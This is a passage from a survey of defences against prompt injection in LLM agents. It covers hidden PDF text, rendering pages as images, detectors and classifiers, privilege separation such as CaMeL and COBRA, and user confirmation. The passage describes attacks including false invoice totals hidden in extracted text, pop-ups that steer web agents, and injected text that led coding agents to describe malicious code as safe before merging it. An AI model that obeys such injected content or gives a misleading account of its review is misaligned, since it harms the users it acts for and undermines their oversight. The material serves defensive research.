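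A well-formed command can also do harm if the tool accepts too much. Von Hippel and Miyazono give the example of a database tool that runs whatever SQL the model writes. They would restrict the tool to a small, safe subset of SQL chosen in advance. If that subset cannot express a deletion, no hidden instruction can make the model delete anything through that tool. They would also like to enforce limits such as 100 weather queries per second. This requires a running count as well as a grammar, because each query is acceptable on its own.

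Software can apply a grammar while the model is writing. At each step, it allows only tokens that could still lead to a valid output, so the model can't produce a malformed request. Alternatively, software can check the finished output and send any error back to the model for another attempt. This is convenient when the error is accidental, but it also gives a model following an attacker's instructions another try.

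Von Hippel and Miyazono offer modest evidence that this matters in practice. Maitai, a company that hosts models and routes requests to them, found structured outputs in 21.2% of its customers' requests and tool calls in 32.7%, with little overlap, so about half of the requests produced something for a program to parse. These figures cover one company's traffic in early 2025, when agents were less common than they are now. Von Hippel and Miyazono describe their list of possible attacks through tools as theoretical and their survey of five company founders as anecdotal.

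Their title also claims more than the argument supports. An applicant who hides a list of skills in a résumé wants a higher ranking, and a grammar for the ranking would accept any score, so LangSec can secure the format of the model's answer but can't make the ranking fair.

### A small language for agents

*CBCL*, O'Connor's language for messages between agents, takes the idea further. It has eight basic kinds of message, such as telling, asking and replying. Agents can teach one another new kinds, in what O'Connor calls dialects, but they have to define each one in terms of the basic eight. The language places three restrictions on a dialect:

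- Its definitions cannot refer back to themselves, directly or in a circle.
- It must stay within fixed limits, including 64 levels of nesting and 8,192 characters of expanded text.
- It cannot redefine any of the eight basic messages.

O'Connor used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the parser accepts exactly the messages in its grammar. Another proof shows that adding a dialect keeps the language deterministic context-free. The proofs don't directly cover the version meant for everyday use, a separate program written in Rust, but tests compare it with the proved parser. The Rust version handles a simple message in under a microsecond, so speed is not a reason to avoid this kind of checking.

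In CBCL, definitions of new messages have a different structure from message content, so an agent's parser, as O'Connor writes, "never conflates instructions with data". But the content of a message can be an ordinary English sentence, and if the receiving agent passes that sentence to a language model, the model may follow it as an instruction. CBCL's guarantees don't cover what agents do with a message. O'Connor tested the parser with hostile messages, such as endlessly expanding definitions, but did not test whether a model would resist hostile text inside a valid message.

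The restrictions also prevent a CBCL dialect from comparing one field with another, confirming that a reply belongs to an earlier conversation, or adding up the items on an invoice. O'Connor accepts these limits to keep the attack surface small, and leaves such work to the application.

### A well-formed payment of the wrong amount

The company in the invoice example could put a strict parser between its agent and its bank. If the agent reads the false total and submits a request to pay an existing supplier $48,000 for a real invoice, the parser will accept it, just as it would accept a request for $4,800, because the supplier number and currency are valid and the amount is a number.

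The parser would stop some other attacks on the same company. If a request can name only suppliers already on the company's list, hidden text cannot cause a payment to a new account through that tool. The company could also set a limit of $10,000 per payment. That would block this request, but the next false invoice could be for $9,900.

Adding up the items on the invoice might expose the false total if the attacker changed only the total, but someone who can alter one number in the extracted text can usually alter the others to match. Comparing the request with the company's own purchase order is a better check, because the sender of the invoice can't edit that record. This works for an order at an agreed price, such as one for office chairs. An electricity bill has no agreed total, so the company would have to compare it with a meter reading or earlier bills and decide how large a difference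 to allow.

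## Removing or flagging hidden content

A company that has no purchase order to check an invoice against can try to catch the false total before the agent reads it. It could remove the parts of the file that people do not see, or rebuild the file from the visible page. Both are forms of sanitisation, because they change what the model receives. The company could also leave the file unchanged and flag it if the visible page does not match the extracted text, or if a classifier, a program that sorts files into harmless and suspicious, marks it as suspicious.

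Some of these methods deal with a difference between two readings of the file, while others guess at the author's intent. A difference is easier to verify, because anyone can confirm that the visible page gives $4,800 and the extracted text gives $48,000. An attacker can also disguise intent.

| Method | What it keeps | What it loses | Difference or intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripping | Most of the text, character for character | Whatever its rules cover, sometimes including accessibility text | Removes some differences |
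| Rebuilding from the page | Everything visible | Accessibility text, attachments and some exact characters | Removes the difference between page and text |
| Comparing two readings | The whole file | Time, and some harmless files held for checking | Finds differences |
| Classifying | The whole file | Harmless files that it blocks by mistake | Mostly guesses at intent |

### Stripping parts of the file

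Invisible content is common in PDFs, and Wermelinger lists legitimate kinds, including metadata, accessibility features and the text that OCR adds to scans. A scanned contract is a picture, often with an invisible copy of its words so that people can search it. Deleting all invisible text from such a scan would leave a text-only model with nothing to read. Stripping can also remove the description of a chart or the replacement text that makes a broken word readable aloud. A company can limit the damage by stripping only the agent's copy, but a blind employee who relies on the agent's summary may still miss the removed information.

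Narrower rules destroy less content but miss more hidden text. OpenDataLoader, a PDF extractor, is advertised as having built-in filters for hidden text, off-page content and invisible layers. Liu and Ming tested it in one configuration against their 11 gaps involving text that is present but not shown. It removed the hidden text in three and returned it in the other eight, including the one that placed text off the page.

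The filter did not help with replaced or reordered text either. OpenDataLoader still returned the wrong words when a font had a false character table, and it returned words in the wrong order in two of the three reading-order tests.

Moonshot's Kimi service dropped most separate hidden paragraphs but often let through shorter hidden text attached to a visible answer. Liu and Ming conclude that such filters recognise particular ways of hiding text but do not check whether the remaining text matches the page.

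### Rebuilding the file from its page

A service can avoid this problem by turning each page into an image and discarding everything else. The model then can't receive a false character table, a hidden layer or replacement text. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence against split-view PDFs, provided the service does it every time.

Their test of Gemini's web chat shows why that condition matters. They added harmless pages to each test document and kept the attack on the last page. None of the 25 gaps worked on documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 worked at 120 pages, including all three gaps with replaced text and all 11 with text present but not shown. Only 12 gaps had worked on one-page documents through Gemini's API, so the web chat went from safer than the API to less safe, without any sign to the user that something had changed.

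Liu and Ming think the probable cause is cost, because rendering pages and processing them with a model takes more work as documents get longer. They inferred this from the service's behaviour, as they could not see how it processed the files. Anthropic documents a similar change in the Claude app for PDFs of more than 100 pages. A company that relies on page images should therefore test its longest documents as well as its typical ones, or split the long ones before uploading.

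Rebuilding also discards useful content. An electronic invoice may include an attachment with the exact amounts, which a picture of the page leaves out. The model may also misread characters, and one wrong character can ruin a change to a program or a bank account number. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, gave coding agents the output of every tool as an image instead of text. The share of programming tasks completed fell from 66% to 56% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 66% to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but stayed at 65% for Kimi-K2.6. On customer service tasks, the loss was at most 2.1 percentage points.

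Rendering a document as an image removes the difference between the page and its extracted text, but it keeps everything that appears in the image. That includes visible commands and faint writing, which the model may read even if a person doesn't. If the file was already a photograph or a scan, rendering it again changes almost nothing.

### Commands that arrive as pictures

Rendering may still make models less likely to follow such commands. Chen, Tsai and colleagues guessed that models follow instructions in images less readily because they are trained mostly on written instructions. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues tested this explanation by giving six models pairs of conflicting instructions, one as text and one in an image. The models could follow either kind on its own, but when the two conflicted they were between 2 and 300 times as likely to follow the text.

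The researchers then trained three open models on harmless instructions presented as images. Attacks through images then succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often, although the training data contained no attacks. The protection could therefore shrink as companies train more agents to work from screenshots.

Pictionary, a proposed defence, turns all untrusted text into images before the model reads it. The test used a pool of attacks from two automated methods and seven experts who spent 144 hours trying to defeat Pictionary. A case counted as a success for the attacker if any attack in the pool worked. On a set of banking tasks, the attack success rate fell from 97.6% to 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 83.3% to 31.0% for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 100% to 97.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

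Pictionary would not by itself protect the company in the invoice example, because it draws text supplied by other software rather than rendering the file's own page. If an extractor has already returned $48,000, the image Pictionary produces will also show $48,000.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, compared different kinds of command by adding them to 191 documents and giving each document to six small or inexpensive models, both as text and as page images. Some commands asked for an extra line after the answer, and others told the model to replace the answer with a fixed phrase. The table shows how often the models complied.

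| Model | Extra line, text | Extra line, image | Replaced answer, text | Replaced answer, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% | 5.0% | 98.7% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% | 0.0% | 29.5% | 1.1% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% | 47.3% | 30.6% | 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9% | 0.6% | 3.6% | 0.0% |

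Rendering helped in every case where the model had obeyed the text, but the choice of model often mattered more. Haiku obeyed fewer commands in plain text than Gemini did in images. Qwen resisted the extra-line command in images but usually obeyed the other kind, so testing only the extra-line command would have made it look safe.

In a separate test, Gemini correctly copied out more than 90% of the extra-line commands in images but carried out only 38%, so misreading the text doesn't explain all of the effect. Legibility still matters, since larger type and higher resolution each made Qwen at least 25 percentage points more likely to replace its answer. The lowest-resolution images were safer, but Qwen also answered ordinary questions about them less well.

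Some services run OCR on the page image and give the model the resulting text. This keeps out words that aren't on the page, but it loses much of the protection of giving the model the image itself. When Liu, Xu and colleagues tested this with Qwen on two kinds of command, the model carried out 71% of commands in the original text, 42% in the OCR text and 1% in the images.

Using images instead of text also lowered some models' scores on questions that required two pieces of evidence. Qwen's score fell from 59 out of 100 to 37, and GPT-5-nano's fell from 87 to 77. The other four models' scores fell little or not at all.

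### Comparing the two readings

Comparing a page with the text extracted from it can reveal disagreements without requiring knowledge of how or why someone hid the text. The consistency check for shrunken images applies the same principle to several sizes of one picture. Liu and Ming's static scanner is a first step that requires less computation and picks out PDFs whose readings might differ.

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that first searches a document's extracted text for passages resembling known commands to a model. It then renders the part of the page where each passage should appear, runs OCR on the image and lists any words from the passage that are missing from the OCR output. The first step alone would produce many false alarms, because a paper about prompt injection may quote such commands in plain view.

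Murray ran the tool on 3,257 papers accepted by ICML in 2025. It took an average of 68 seconds per paper and flagged three, all false alarms. ICML's organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, so the authors may have removed them from the published versions, or the tool may have missed them. The tool also found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that Murray had collected. But Murray found most of these documents by searching the web for well-known injection phrases, some of which are also on the tool's default list, so the result is weaker evidence that the tool detects prompts with unusual wording.

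PhantomLint first tries to identify text intended as a command, and compares only that text with the page. It would probably skip the invoice's false total and a list of skills hidden in a résumé, because neither resembles a command. The comparison looks for extracted words that are missing from the page, so it would not detect a contract whose words were extracted in a different order, or a clause that the extractor left out.

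The more expensive detector in the résumé study by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues avoids the first problem because it compares the whole text with every page. They estimate that 92.7% of its flags were correct, a somewhat higher share than for their cheaper detector. It took about 25 seconds and cost about 1.3 cents per résumé. Checking all of the nearly 200,000 résumés this way would have taken about 1,380 hours of processing and cost $2,680, compared with 75 hours and $20 for the cheaper detector.

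That is a lot for initially screening every job application, but very little for checking an invoice worth thousands of dollars. The method also exceeded the time limit on some résumés, most of them longer than 20 pages. The researchers suggest comparing one page at a time, which would shorten each task but require more calls to the model.

Any comparison also needs a way to estimate what a person would see. OCR software can read off-white letters on a white page that a person would miss, so a comparison that relies on it may wrongly count them as visible. Murray's tool blurs low-contrast areas before reading them to reduce this problem. A comparison would also flag accurate image descriptions written for blind readers, because they don't normally appear on the page. Exempting all descriptions would let an attacker hide instructions in them, so they need a separate check against the picture.

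### Classifying files as suspicious

A classifier learns from examples of harmless and malicious files. Researchers often judge one by three numbers:

- **Recall** is the share of malicious files that it flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged files that are malicious.
- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

In *CrackedPDFs* (July 2026), Thienpreecha and Subramanian introduced a collection of 29,322 generated PDFs for testing classifiers. They made 4,983 base documents and added hidden instructions to copies of them, which gave 9,774 malicious files. The harmless files included a matched control for each malicious file in the test set, made from the same base document. These controls make it harder for a classifier to succeed just by recognising traces of the software that made the files.

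Their best detector combined features of the PDF's structure with the extracted text. On 2,919 test files that it had not seen in training, it gave these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 973 files with hidden instructions | 971 | 2 |
| 1,946 harmless files | 78 | 1,868 |

The detector caught 971 of 973 attacks (99.8% recall), and 971 of the 1,049 items it flagged were attacks (92.6% precision), giving an F1 of 0.960. PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta that received only the extracted text, missed about three-quarters of the attacks (25.2% recall). Extraction had discarded the evidence of how each passage appeared on the page. Structure alone was not enough either, as the better of two detectors that used only structure reached an F1 of 0.651.

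These scores depend on the mix of files tested. A third of the test files were malicious, compared with about 1% in the résumé study. If the detector kept the same error rates on 10,000 files, 100 of them malicious, it would catch nearly all of the attacks but also flag about 400 harmless files, so four in five warnings would be false. Almost all of the false alarms in the test came from the matched controls, so the false alarm rate in an office would depend on how many of its harmless files resembled them.

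A simple classifier that counted words got a perfect but misleading score, because it relied partly on markers and stock phrases left by the researchers' own generator. Thienpreecha and Subramanian excluded it from their main claim. They also tested the combined detector on attack types left out of its training. For one type, which spread a message across the text as an acrostic, the detector ranked the malicious file above its harmless match only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance.

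Thienpreecha and Subramanian warn that their results do not establish robustness in the real world. The harmless files were synthetic one-page documents, and the test did not include scans or attackers who adapted to the detector. Real résumés were much harder for general-purpose classifiers. In a test by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues on 10,000 résumés, a detector called DataSentinel caught 87 of the 100 that had been manipulated. But its precision was 0.9%, so it must have flagged more than 9,000 résumés.

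A classifier can also remove the passages it flags as suspicious. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues tested DataFilter, which uses a model to rewrite documents without injected instructions. It cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 mini from 82.1% to 32.1%, but the share of tasks the model answered correctly also fell, from 98% to 88%. The result applies only to the attacks tested, as with training a model to ignore injections.

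### Attacks that look like ordinary requests

A classifier has fewer signs of an attack to detect when the attacker asks for something normal. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026), using a benchmark called AdaptiveVPI. They made 360 test cases from copies of ten real websites, each with a pop-up that looked like an ordinary notice, such as a request to sign in again. The pop-up's button led to an attacker's page or downloaded a file, but its destination did not appear on the screen. An attack succeeded if the agent downloaded the file, typed into a fake sign-in form or granted a permission before a defence stopped it.

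An automated attacker could revise each pop-up for up to 10 rounds, using feedback from the defence. The researchers tested 10 defence configurations with agents that saw only the screen and 11 with agents that also received a list of the page's buttons and fields.

| Test | Screen only | Screen and page elements |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, original attack | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Average across defences, adapted attack | 91.87% | 91.99% |
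| SnapGuard, original attack | 24.3% | 15.9% |
| SnapGuard, adapted attack | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Most of the defences had barely reduced the original attack, so the attacker had little to overcome. SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots, was an exception, but nearly all its alarms came from a measure of the page's visual complexity, so changing the page's appearance defeated it most of the time. Several defences had almost completely stopped an older set of pop-ups that openly stated their harmful purpose, which suggests that these defences had learned to recognise suspicious wording more than dangerous actions.

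The researchers also retrained one detector, WARD, on their attack pages. It then stopped all of the attacks in their test, but its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% for both types of agent to 38.9% for one and 76.7% for the other. Real and false sign-in requests can look the same, so a detector that blocks the false ones will tend to block real ones too. The web address behind the button would be better evidence of whether a request is real than the wording.

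This is strong evidence that an attacker can defeat detectors by making a request look normal, but it does not measure how often a malicious PDF or image would fool an agent. The attacks were web pages, the main tests used one small open model, and some defences were only warnings in the agent's instructions. The benchmark did not test rendering a page or comparing it with its extracted text.

Comparing the rendered page with the extracted text could still catch an invoice that displays one total and hides another in its text, even if both numbers looked ordinary. It would not help with an invoice that openly asked for payment to a new account, because the page and the text would agree. A classifier might flag that invoice, but real notices from suppliers that had changed banks would look much the same.

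## Separating the model that reads from the part that acts

An invoice that openly asks for payment to a new account can pass every check on the file and still mislead the agent that reads it. Designers can therefore assume that some files will mislead the model, and limit what the agent can do after reading them. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action. They consider it extremely hard to make a model immune to injection, but think a system built around a vulnerable model may still be secure.

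The usual method is privilege separation, in which the part of a system exposed to untrusted input cannot take sensitive actions. In an agent, one model reads the file, and another model or an ordinary program decides what to do.

### The confused deputy

The NCSC's David C compared a language model to a confused deputy, a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone else. Suppose several people share a computer with a program that converts documents. The program charges for each job, so it has permission to change the billing file, but its users don't. If a user names the billing file as the place to save a converted document, the program overwrites the billing records. The program contains no malicious code and is allowed to write to that file, but it was given that permission to charge users, not to save their documents.

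An agent that obeys a hidden instruction makes the same mistake. Whoever wrote the file cannot open the user's mailbox, but the agent can, and it does so on that person's behalf.

A programmer can fix the document converter by attaching the customer's permissions to each request, so that the program saves a result only where that customer could. This requires a record of who asked for what. An ordinary agent has no such record, because the user's request and the file's contents are in the same context, and a tool call doesn't show which of them prompted it. Privilege separation addresses this by making some decisions before the file enters the context, or by recording where each value came from.

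### Choosing the actions before reading

In the most restrictive design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, the model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions that the developer wrote in advance. A customer service chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order, or open the page for changing a password. The results never go back to the model, so nothing in them can influence it. The agent therefore can't do any job that requires it to read a file and respond to the contents.

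A more flexible design is plan-then-execute, in which the model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to the boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. A hidden instruction in a calendar entry cannot add a call or change the recipient, though it can still change the email's contents.

The dual-LLM design, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, also keeps the file's contents away from the model that plans. Finding an email address in a document and writing to it would work like this:

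1. A privileged model receives the user's request and makes the plan. It can use tools but never sees untrusted text.
2. It asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, to find the address in the document.
3. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, stores the answer under a name such as ADDRESS.
4. The privileged model writes an instruction to send the email to ADDRESS, without seeing what the name stands for.
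5. The orchestrator fills in the real address when it calls the email tool.

The software around the model works something like a parameterised query. The value filled in cannot change the plan, but nothing checks that the value is correct.

For a task with many files, a designer can give each file its own quarantined model and accept only a very simple answer from each model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the example of an agent that collects this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. Each quarantined model answers only whether its file is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file ends up on the list of invoices, which its author could also have achieved by sending a real one.

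### The invoice with a plan

Suppose the company in the invoice example adopts plan-then-execute with a quarantined reader. A clerk asks the agent to pay an invoice from a furniture supplier. The plan is to read the total from the invoice and then pay that supplier the total.

If the PDF contains a hidden instruction to email the company's accounts to a stranger, the instruction fails because the plan has no email step and the quarantined model cannot add one, however persuasive the text is.

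Separating the two models does not stop a false total. The quarantined model reads $48,000 in the extracted text, the orchestrator puts that number into the payment, and the company overpays by $43,200, even though every step follows the plan that the clerk's request produced.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this weakness matters. In these attacks, text from a stranger imitates a part of a tool's output that the agent trusts, such as the name of an email's sender. The attacks exploit a parser differential between the email program and the language model: the program treats the text as the body of one message, but the model may take part of it for a second message from someone else.

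One study tested agents running GPT-5.2 on a modified version of AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates email, banking, travel booking and other office tasks. Injected instructions succeeded in between 0% and 0.7% of cases, whatever the defence. False data succeeded in 49.1% of cases with no added defence. The defences that still let through between 22.2% and 50.0% of false-data attacks included plan-then-execute and the dual-LLM design. Only the strict setting of a system called CaMeL stopped all 108 false-data attacks.

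### CaMeL and the origin of each value

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, in 2025. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, having seen "alarmingly little progress" in the previous two and a half years.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL extends Willison's two-model design. The privileged model writes the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it. For every value, the interpreter records the sources it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its input values and their records, then allows or denies the call. For example, one policy allows a password change only if the new password came from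 the user.

These records address the confused deputy problem. The agent can use the user's authority to change a password, but only to one that the user chose.

Nikolaou and colleagues write a similar rule for payments in a logical notation:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point in every possible run", and a value is tainted if it came from an untrusted source or from the quarantined model. So the rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount came from material a stranger could have written. The system checks rules like this against the plan before any tool runs, so that it doesn't start a task the policy would later stop. It could express 22 of 28 CaMeL policies this way. The other six depend on facts that are available only while the task is running.

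The payment rule would stop the $48,000 payment because the number came from the PDF. It would also stop a correct payment of $4,800, since the rule is based on where a number came from, not whether it is right. To pay anyone, the company needs an amount that the supplier cannot alter. That amount could come from a purchase order or from the clerk, who has seen $4,800 on the page and can type it into the approval form. If the program then compares the typed amount with the $48,000 in the extracted text, it will find a mismatch and stop the payment.

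### How well CaMeL works

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and completed a comparable number of tasks. Later tests support the security claim but show a larger drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, includes a run of CaMeL on the full AgentDojo benchmark. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran the benchmark's banking tasks with the policies switched off and on.

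| Test of CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, full benchmark | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, full benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not tested | 49 of 97 (51%) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, GPT-5.2, policies off | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, GPT-5.2, policies on | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 (38%) |

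The completion rates differ partly because the tests used different models and set-ups. *SecureClaw* used an adapted version of CaMeL's released code, and the changes may have lowered CaMeL's completion rate. Within the banking tests, where such differences affect the comparison less, the policies nearly halved the number of tasks completed.

The zeros in the table also need careful interpretation. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of banking task and attack by what each attack required. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that would not normally appear in the plan, so planning before reading was generally enough to defeat it. Only the other 47 tested whether tracking the origin of values added any protection.

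Planning first can also fail when the task itself depends on instructions in a file. In one banking task, the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the planning model wrote a program that could call any of the tools, depending on what the file contained. With the policies off, an attacker could use that program to regain control of the agent.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program changes a variable only if the user's bank balance is above a certain level. CaMeL marks the variable as secret if the program changes it but not if the program leaves it unchanged, even though an unchanged variable also reveals something about the balance. Researchers have known about this kind of leak in ordinary programs for decades.

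They responded with a small programming language for agents and a computer-checked proof that its tracking has no such gaps. An agent built in this language, Randori, resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL was also not designed to stop this kind of attack. Tracking can show that a payment order came from a file, but that is no reason to refuse the order if the user has told the agent to trust the file.

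### When to take tools away

A designer can remove dangerous tools before the agent reads anything untrusted, instead of checking every value. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) uses a framework called PlanTERS to prove that this prevents leaks under certain conditions.

In one example, Alice asks an agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her private account number, reads the email and shows her the summary. It can also fetch web pages, so an instruction in the email could make it send her account number to an attacker's website. A monitor, a program that every tool call must pass through, can prevent this by revoking web access as soon as the agent reads the email. Dongol calls this a fence. The model may still try to fetch the page, but the monitor blocks the request.

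To define a leak, Dongol compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. The reference has the same plan and the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted text. Suppose an attacker wants to know which of two values Alice's private data has. The attacker can tell them apart if some email would make the agent send the attacker different messages in the two cases. Slightly simplified, let A be the set of pairs that an attacker can tell apart using the real agent, and let R be the set for the reference agent. The real agent is relatively secure if

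A ⊆ R.

The guarantee is that an injected instruction reveals nothing to the attacker that a genuine request wouldn't have. Suppose Alice has told her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If an injected instruction makes the assistant send the calendar, that doesn't count as a leak, because a genuine request would have revealed the same thing. It would be a leak if the instruction made the assistant add a password reset code, since no meeting request would have produced one.

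Dongol's fence theorem covers a monitor that revokes every tool an injection could call, does so at the first untrusted read and never gives the tools back. Under such a monitor, every plan is relatively secure. A proof assistant checked the theorem, which holds for any text an attacker might write and so offers something that no measured attack success rate can. It depends on several assumptions:

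- A trusted program runs a plan that existed before the agent read anything untrusted.
- Every tool call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor, and the attacker cannot see its refusals.
- Each injection the model obeys produces a single tool call, and private data does not affect when the model obeys.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. A difference only in the number of messages does not count as a leak.
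- The attacker cannot write to the sources that the plan trusts, which rules out a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders.

If an agent reads an email, looks up a secret, and only then gives up its ability to send messages, the model can send the secret before it loses that ability.

The theorem does not cover agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, which includes the ordinary agent loop. These agents have no plan fixed in advance, so there is no reference agent to compare them with.

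The theorem also covers only leaks. Overpaying a supplier doesn't reveal private data, so the theorem doesn't apply to the invoice example. A fence around the payment tool would stop the false payment, but only by preventing the agent from paying any invoice it had read. Dongol points out that a monitor that refuses everything is also relatively secure, so developers have to test separately whether the agent can still do its job.

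### Agents that work from screenshots

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are especially hard to split into a reader and an actor, because each action depends on the latest screenshot, and a planner that isn't allowed to see the screen lacks that information. Clicks are also more ambiguous than ordinary tool calls such as sending an email, because a click at the same point could open a menu or confirm a bank transfer, depending on what is on the screen.

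*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, January 2026) showed that separation is still possible if the planner anticipates what may appear on screen. Before seeing the screen, the planner writes one program with a branch for each likely situation, such as a cookie notice covering the page. A quarantined model looks at the screenshots, answers queries from the program and finds the buttons to click. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four in AgentDojo, and about half of each plan consisted of alternatives that the agent never used.

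With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the computer, the design completed 31 of 109 tasks (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) within five attempts. Foerster and colleagues give the 57% figure for how much performance the design can retain, but it applies only if someone can recognise which of the five attempts succeeded.

An attacker cannot add a new action to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's website. The researchers tried two defenses, comparing the screenshot with the page's code and having a second model check the first. Neither worked reliably without also blocking harmless pages.

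*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, October 2026) offered a better defence, a system called COBRA. It attaches limits to each branch before the agent sees the screen. The limits cover which websites the agent may contact and, if the planner has an approved description of a website, which operations and values it may use there. COBRA then inspects the network request that a click sends. This largely solves the problem of vague actions, because a request to a bank's server can specify an operation and an amount even though the click did not.

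The researchers tested COBRA on their own benchmark. Branch steering succeeded in 94.4% of cases against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against the earlier separated design, but in none of 199 cases against COBRA. COBRA completed 97% as many harmless tasks as the earlier design. The researchers built this benchmark around the protections they wanted to test, so an outside benchmark shows COBRA's limits better. On the outside benchmark, 14 of 19 attacks that sent an unauthorised request succeeded when COBRA had no descriptions of the websites' operations, and none succeeded when it had them. Few agents can count on having these descriptions, since website owners may have little reason to publish them.

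Separating the two still makes an agent considerably less useful. With Claude Sonnet 5 both planning and looking at the screen, COBRA completed 140 of 361 tasks within five attempts, while an ordinary agent using the same model completed 184. COBRA also can't enforce a limit on a value that never appears in a network request. If a shop's checkout request lists the items but not the total, COBRA has to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement might imitate it. The company with the false invoice has much the same problem.

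### What the user confirms

Asking the user to confirm a sensitive action seems a natural remedy for a confused deputy, because the user has the authority that the agent would be using. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend confirmation where possible but warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Even an alert user can't give meaningful approval if the confirmation request is based on the model's misreading of the file.

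Choi and colleagues demonstrated this with three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A user asked each agent to review a proposed change to a software project and merge it if it was safe. The attacker's text led each model to treat the new code as already inspected and harmless. All three agents asked for permission before merging, but the reasoning they displayed described harmless code, so the merge looked safe. A developer could have found the malicious code by opening the change separately, but that would have meant doing the review assigned to the agent.

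The wording of a confirmation matters for the same reason. If the agent asks, "Pay the furniture invoice?", the clerk remembers a page showing $4,800 and agrees. If it asks, "Pay $48,000 to this supplier?", the clerk has a chance to notice the error. The amount has to come from the payment request itself, because a summary written by the model could repeat a false description of what the tool will do.

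Dongol draws a related distinction between approving a tool and approving an exact call. Suppose Alice approves a reply to an email, and her approval lets the agent send any one message. An injected instruction can make the agent send her private data first, and the monitor then blocks the reply she wanted. If her approval covers only the exact message she read, the monitor blocks any message that differs from it. Someone who can time the agent's messages may still learn whether the private data matches the approved reply, but this leak is far smaller.

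If a task needs a critical value that neither the user nor an authorised source has supplied, COBRA prompts the user for it during planning, before the agent reads anything untrusted. In the invoice example, the clerk would look at the page and enter $4,800. This prevents the agent's mistaken reading from influencing the answer, but the clerk has to do some of the work the company wanted to automate. It also doesn't help if the visible page is false.

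### The cost in usefulness

Separation has the greatest drawbacks when the right action depends on what the agent reads. If a user asks an agent to deal with whatever is in the inbox, neither the user nor the planner can write a complete plan in advance. When Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on such tasks, none combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed. Some defences that control an agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run as an unprotected agent, or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

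Models have become better at ignoring instructions in files, which may also weaken the case for separation. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 with no added defence obeyed only 0.2% of these instructions, so there was almost nothing left for separation to prevent. But those tests used fixed attacks, and attackers who adapt have often done much better against trained models. Separation keeps new actions out of the plan even when the model fails to resist any of the instructions.

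Defenders of separation reply that better engineering can recover much of the lost usefulness. A planner has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing it, so it needs to know the output's format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed descriptions of these formats to perform reasonably well, and describes adding them as a modest, one-time job for developers. Foerster and colleagues note that a stronger planner can also make the agent more useful without weakening the separation. In the tests by Nikolaou and colleagues, 22 of the 97 tasks failed both with and without their extra checks because the plan did not do what the user wanted.

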